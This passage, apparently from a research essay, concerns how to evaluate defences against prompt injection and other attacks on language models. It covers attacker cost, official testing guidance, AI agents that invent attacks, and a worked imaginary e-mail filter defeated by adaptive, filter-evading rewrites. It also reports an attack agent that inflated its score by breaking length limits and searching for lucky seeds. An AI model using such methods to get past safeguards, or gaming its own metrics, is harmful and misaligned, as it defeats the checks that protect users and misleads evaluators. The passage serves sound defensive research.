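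Rando and colleagues suggest that a paper should say whether it aims to expose a real vulnerability or to advance scientific understanding. A convincing demonstration can be enough to expose a vulnerability, even without an exact measure of harm. For scientific understanding, they recommend studying narrow problems with formal definitions, such as image perturbations confined to a norm ball.

### Whether the attacker's cost should count

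Researchers disagree about how hard a tester should try. Carlini and colleagues want designers to assume an "infinitely thorough" attacker who keeps trying for as long as it takes. They point out that almost no realistic attacker could run 100 steps of a gradient search but not 1,000. Nasr and colleagues took the same approach.

The opposing view is that real attackers have limited resources, so a defence is useful if it makes most attacks impractical. Studies of filtered training data already measure how much computation or money an attacker needs to restore the missing knowledge. Rando and colleagues discuss a related argument, that layers of imperfect safeguards may make failure rare enough. They accept that such layers protect users but object that complicated, secret systems are hard to test properly, and that rare failures matter more as models become more capable.

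Stating precisely what a defence is claimed to achieve resolves part of the dispute. A single successful attack refutes the claim that no attack works, but only a successful attack costing less than $10,000 refutes the claim that an attack costs at least that much.

The cost of one attack also depends on how often the attacker can reuse it. Let $F$ be the cost of developing the attack, $m$ the cost of each attempt, $n$ the number of attempts and $p$ the chance that each succeeds. The average cost of a success is

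$$\frac{F/n + m}{p}.$$

If an attack costs $F$ = $20,000 to develop and $m$ = $0.10 per attempt, and $p$ = 5% of attempts succeed, each success costs about $400 over 1,000 attempts but $2.40 over a million. Giving each user a different secret key, or changing the key often, can force the attacker to pay the development cost again.

An estimate of the effort an attack takes, in dollars or expert hours, goes out of date because computation gets cheaper and AI agents now do some of the work that took an expert days. Papers should also give the number of queries and arithmetic operations, the date, and the tools used.

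The most useful result is a curve showing how the attacker's success rate rises with effort, extended until it levels off. The end of the curve shows whether the defence has any weakness, and the beginning shows how well it resists casual abuse. The beginning matters more for an online service, which can suspend an account after repeated attempts, than for a model whose weights anyone can download. If one successful attack could cause a disaster, the end matters most in both cases.

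### Official guidance

NIST, the US standards agency, recommends adaptive testing. *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, which it published in January 2025, is based on prompt-injection tests in AgentDojo. New attacks developed for the agent under test raised the success rate from 11% to 81%. In another test, repeating each attack 25 times raised the average success rate from 57% to 80%. NIST advised testers to adapt their attacks to the system, allow repeated attempts and report results for each kind of task, since some successful attacks do far more harm than others.

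The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for Evaluating Misuse Safeguards of Frontier AI Systems* (2025) recommends that developers first state which misuse they want to prevent and which attackers they have in mind, then describe their safeguards, gather evidence that they are sufficient, and plan to reassess them after release. A safeguard that only makes misuse harder can therefore be sufficient if the developer can explain why the added difficulty is enough to deter the attackers it named, though neither document sets a pass mark.

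### Automated attack research as the minimum

*Claudini* argues that designers should have to show that a new defence survives attacks invented by AI agents, and its results make a good case for this. On a 70-billion-parameter model trained to resist prompt injection, the agents' best algorithms succeeded on all 50 test instructions, while the best published algorithm succeeded on 82% after automatic tuning. Agents also make it practical for small teams and reviewers to run a serious attack.

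The objection is that a weak automated attacker gives false reassurance. In the same study, the result depended heavily on which agent was used and what it could read. One of the four agents did worse than the best tuned published algorithm. With access to the full library of earlier attacks, Claude Opus 4.6 reduced the error on its training task to 0.12, compared with 2.12 when it started from GCG alone. An agent attacking a new kind of defence would have no such library.

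Agents can also improve their scores without improving the attack. After running out of better ideas, one agent made the attack string longer than allowed and searched for lucky random seeds, which did not help on new targets. The algorithms in the study need the model's gradients and try to force a particular output, so they would be of little use against a program that blocks forbidden actions.

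Something similar has happened in image research. Croce and Hein offered AutoAttack as a "minimal test" for new defences, but several later papers treat a good AutoAttack score as their main evidence. The same could happen with automated research if designers run a cheap agent for an afternoon and report that it found nothing.

The proposal is sound if reviewers count a defence as failed when an agent breaks it, but treat survival as passing only a preliminary test. For survival to count as evidence, designers should report which agent they used, what it could read and how much computation it had. They should also show that the same agent, with the same resources, can break similar older defences and find a planted weakness.

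### What each type of claim requires

No single test suits every defence, because designers make different claims and a different result would refute each one.

| Claim | What the designers should show | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| A proof of robustness | A set of changes that covers realistic attacks, and code whose arithmetic matches the theorem | One changed answer inside the set, beyond any error rate the proof allows |
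| A filter or detector stops attacks | Results against an attack that includes the filter, and false-alarm rates on realistic inputs | An attack that passes the filter and still works more often than claimed |
| Random changes disrupt attacks | An attack that averages over more and more random draws until success stops rising | One input that works under most draws |
| Filtered training data removes knowledge | The cost of restoring it, and tests with the knowledge supplied in the prompt | A cheaper way to restore or supply it |
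| Filtered training data removes poison | Tests with poison chosen to pass the filter | Poison that survives and still changes the model |
| Limits on actions contain an attack | The rules, who writes them, and how many ordinary tasks the agent can still complete | A forbidden action that goes through |

A certified accuracy figure covers only the test inputs and, as Carlini and colleagues point out, guarantees nothing about any others. A deployed system can compute a new certificate for each input, as smoothing does, but its designers must then specify what the system should do when the certificate is too small.

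A filter's evaluation should report false-alarm rates at a range of thresholds, because the designers can choose a single threshold that makes the filter look good. Carlini and colleagues recommend plotting performance on ordinary inputs against the threshold. Evaluators need to adapt the attack again at each threshold, since the best attack may differ between a strict filter and a lenient one.

An estimate of how hard it is to recover filtered knowledge should count the work of finding and preparing the data as well as the computation. The designers should also tune the attack used for the estimate, because a badly chosen learning rate can make a model look resistant.

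Designers who limit an agent's actions should say which harms the rules don't cover. The guarantee in *APEX*, for example, assumes that the system has correctly turned the user's request into rules and keeps accurate records of what each tool returned. It does not cover harm within an action the user approved, such as a reply to an e-mail thread whose content the attacker controls. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) reviewed 116 papers and found no benchmark for attacks that build up over several sessions or lie hidden in a model's weights.

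### The requirements applied to an imagined paper

Suppose a paper introduces MailSieve, an "attack-agnostic" defence for an e-mail assistant that blocks any message containing a stretch of improbable text. MailSieve also uses erase-and-check, with a small classifier as the safety filter and a proof that covers up to 20 appended tokens. On 100 tasks, published injections succeed 60% of the time without MailSieve and 2% with it. An adaptive version of GCG succeeds 1% of the time. Of 1,000 ordinary messages, MailSieve wrongly blocks four, all newsletters.

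The proof may be correct, but it covers too narrow a set of changes. An attacker who writes an e-mail controls all of its text and can word an instruction so that the classifier never recognises it. The designers should present the proof as protection against added strings only. They should also report how often the classifier recognises instructions that people have tried to disguise using plain wording.

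The adaptive attack did worse than the published ones, which is a warning sign. It is also the wrong kind of attack, because it uses GCG, which produces the improbable text that MailSieve is best at catching. A reviewer could ask the designers to exempt messages about travel bookings from the filter and run their attack again. If the attack found that gap for only 15 of the 100 tasks, its 1% success rate on the full system would be very little evidence that the system is robust.

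The false-alarm rate also needs more testing. With four errors in 1,000, the true rate could plausibly be between 0.1% and 1%, so an office that receives 10,000 messages a day might lose between 10 and 100 of them. Newsletters are unusually easy to read, so the designers should add invoices, computer code, messages in several languages and e-mails full of typing errors.

Suppose the designers then let a language model rewrite each injection using MailSieve's verdicts, with up to 500 attempts per task. The attacker succeeds on 8% of tasks at the first attempt, 31% within 50 and 54% within 500, and its success rate is still rising at that point. The designers can say that MailSieve blocks most published attacks and that this attacker needed several hundred attempts to succeed on half the tasks, but they can no longer say that it stops prompt injection. MailSieve could still be useful if the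 assistant's provider notices and blocks senders who keep trying. It would help little against an attacker who can practise on a private copy and send only the version that works.
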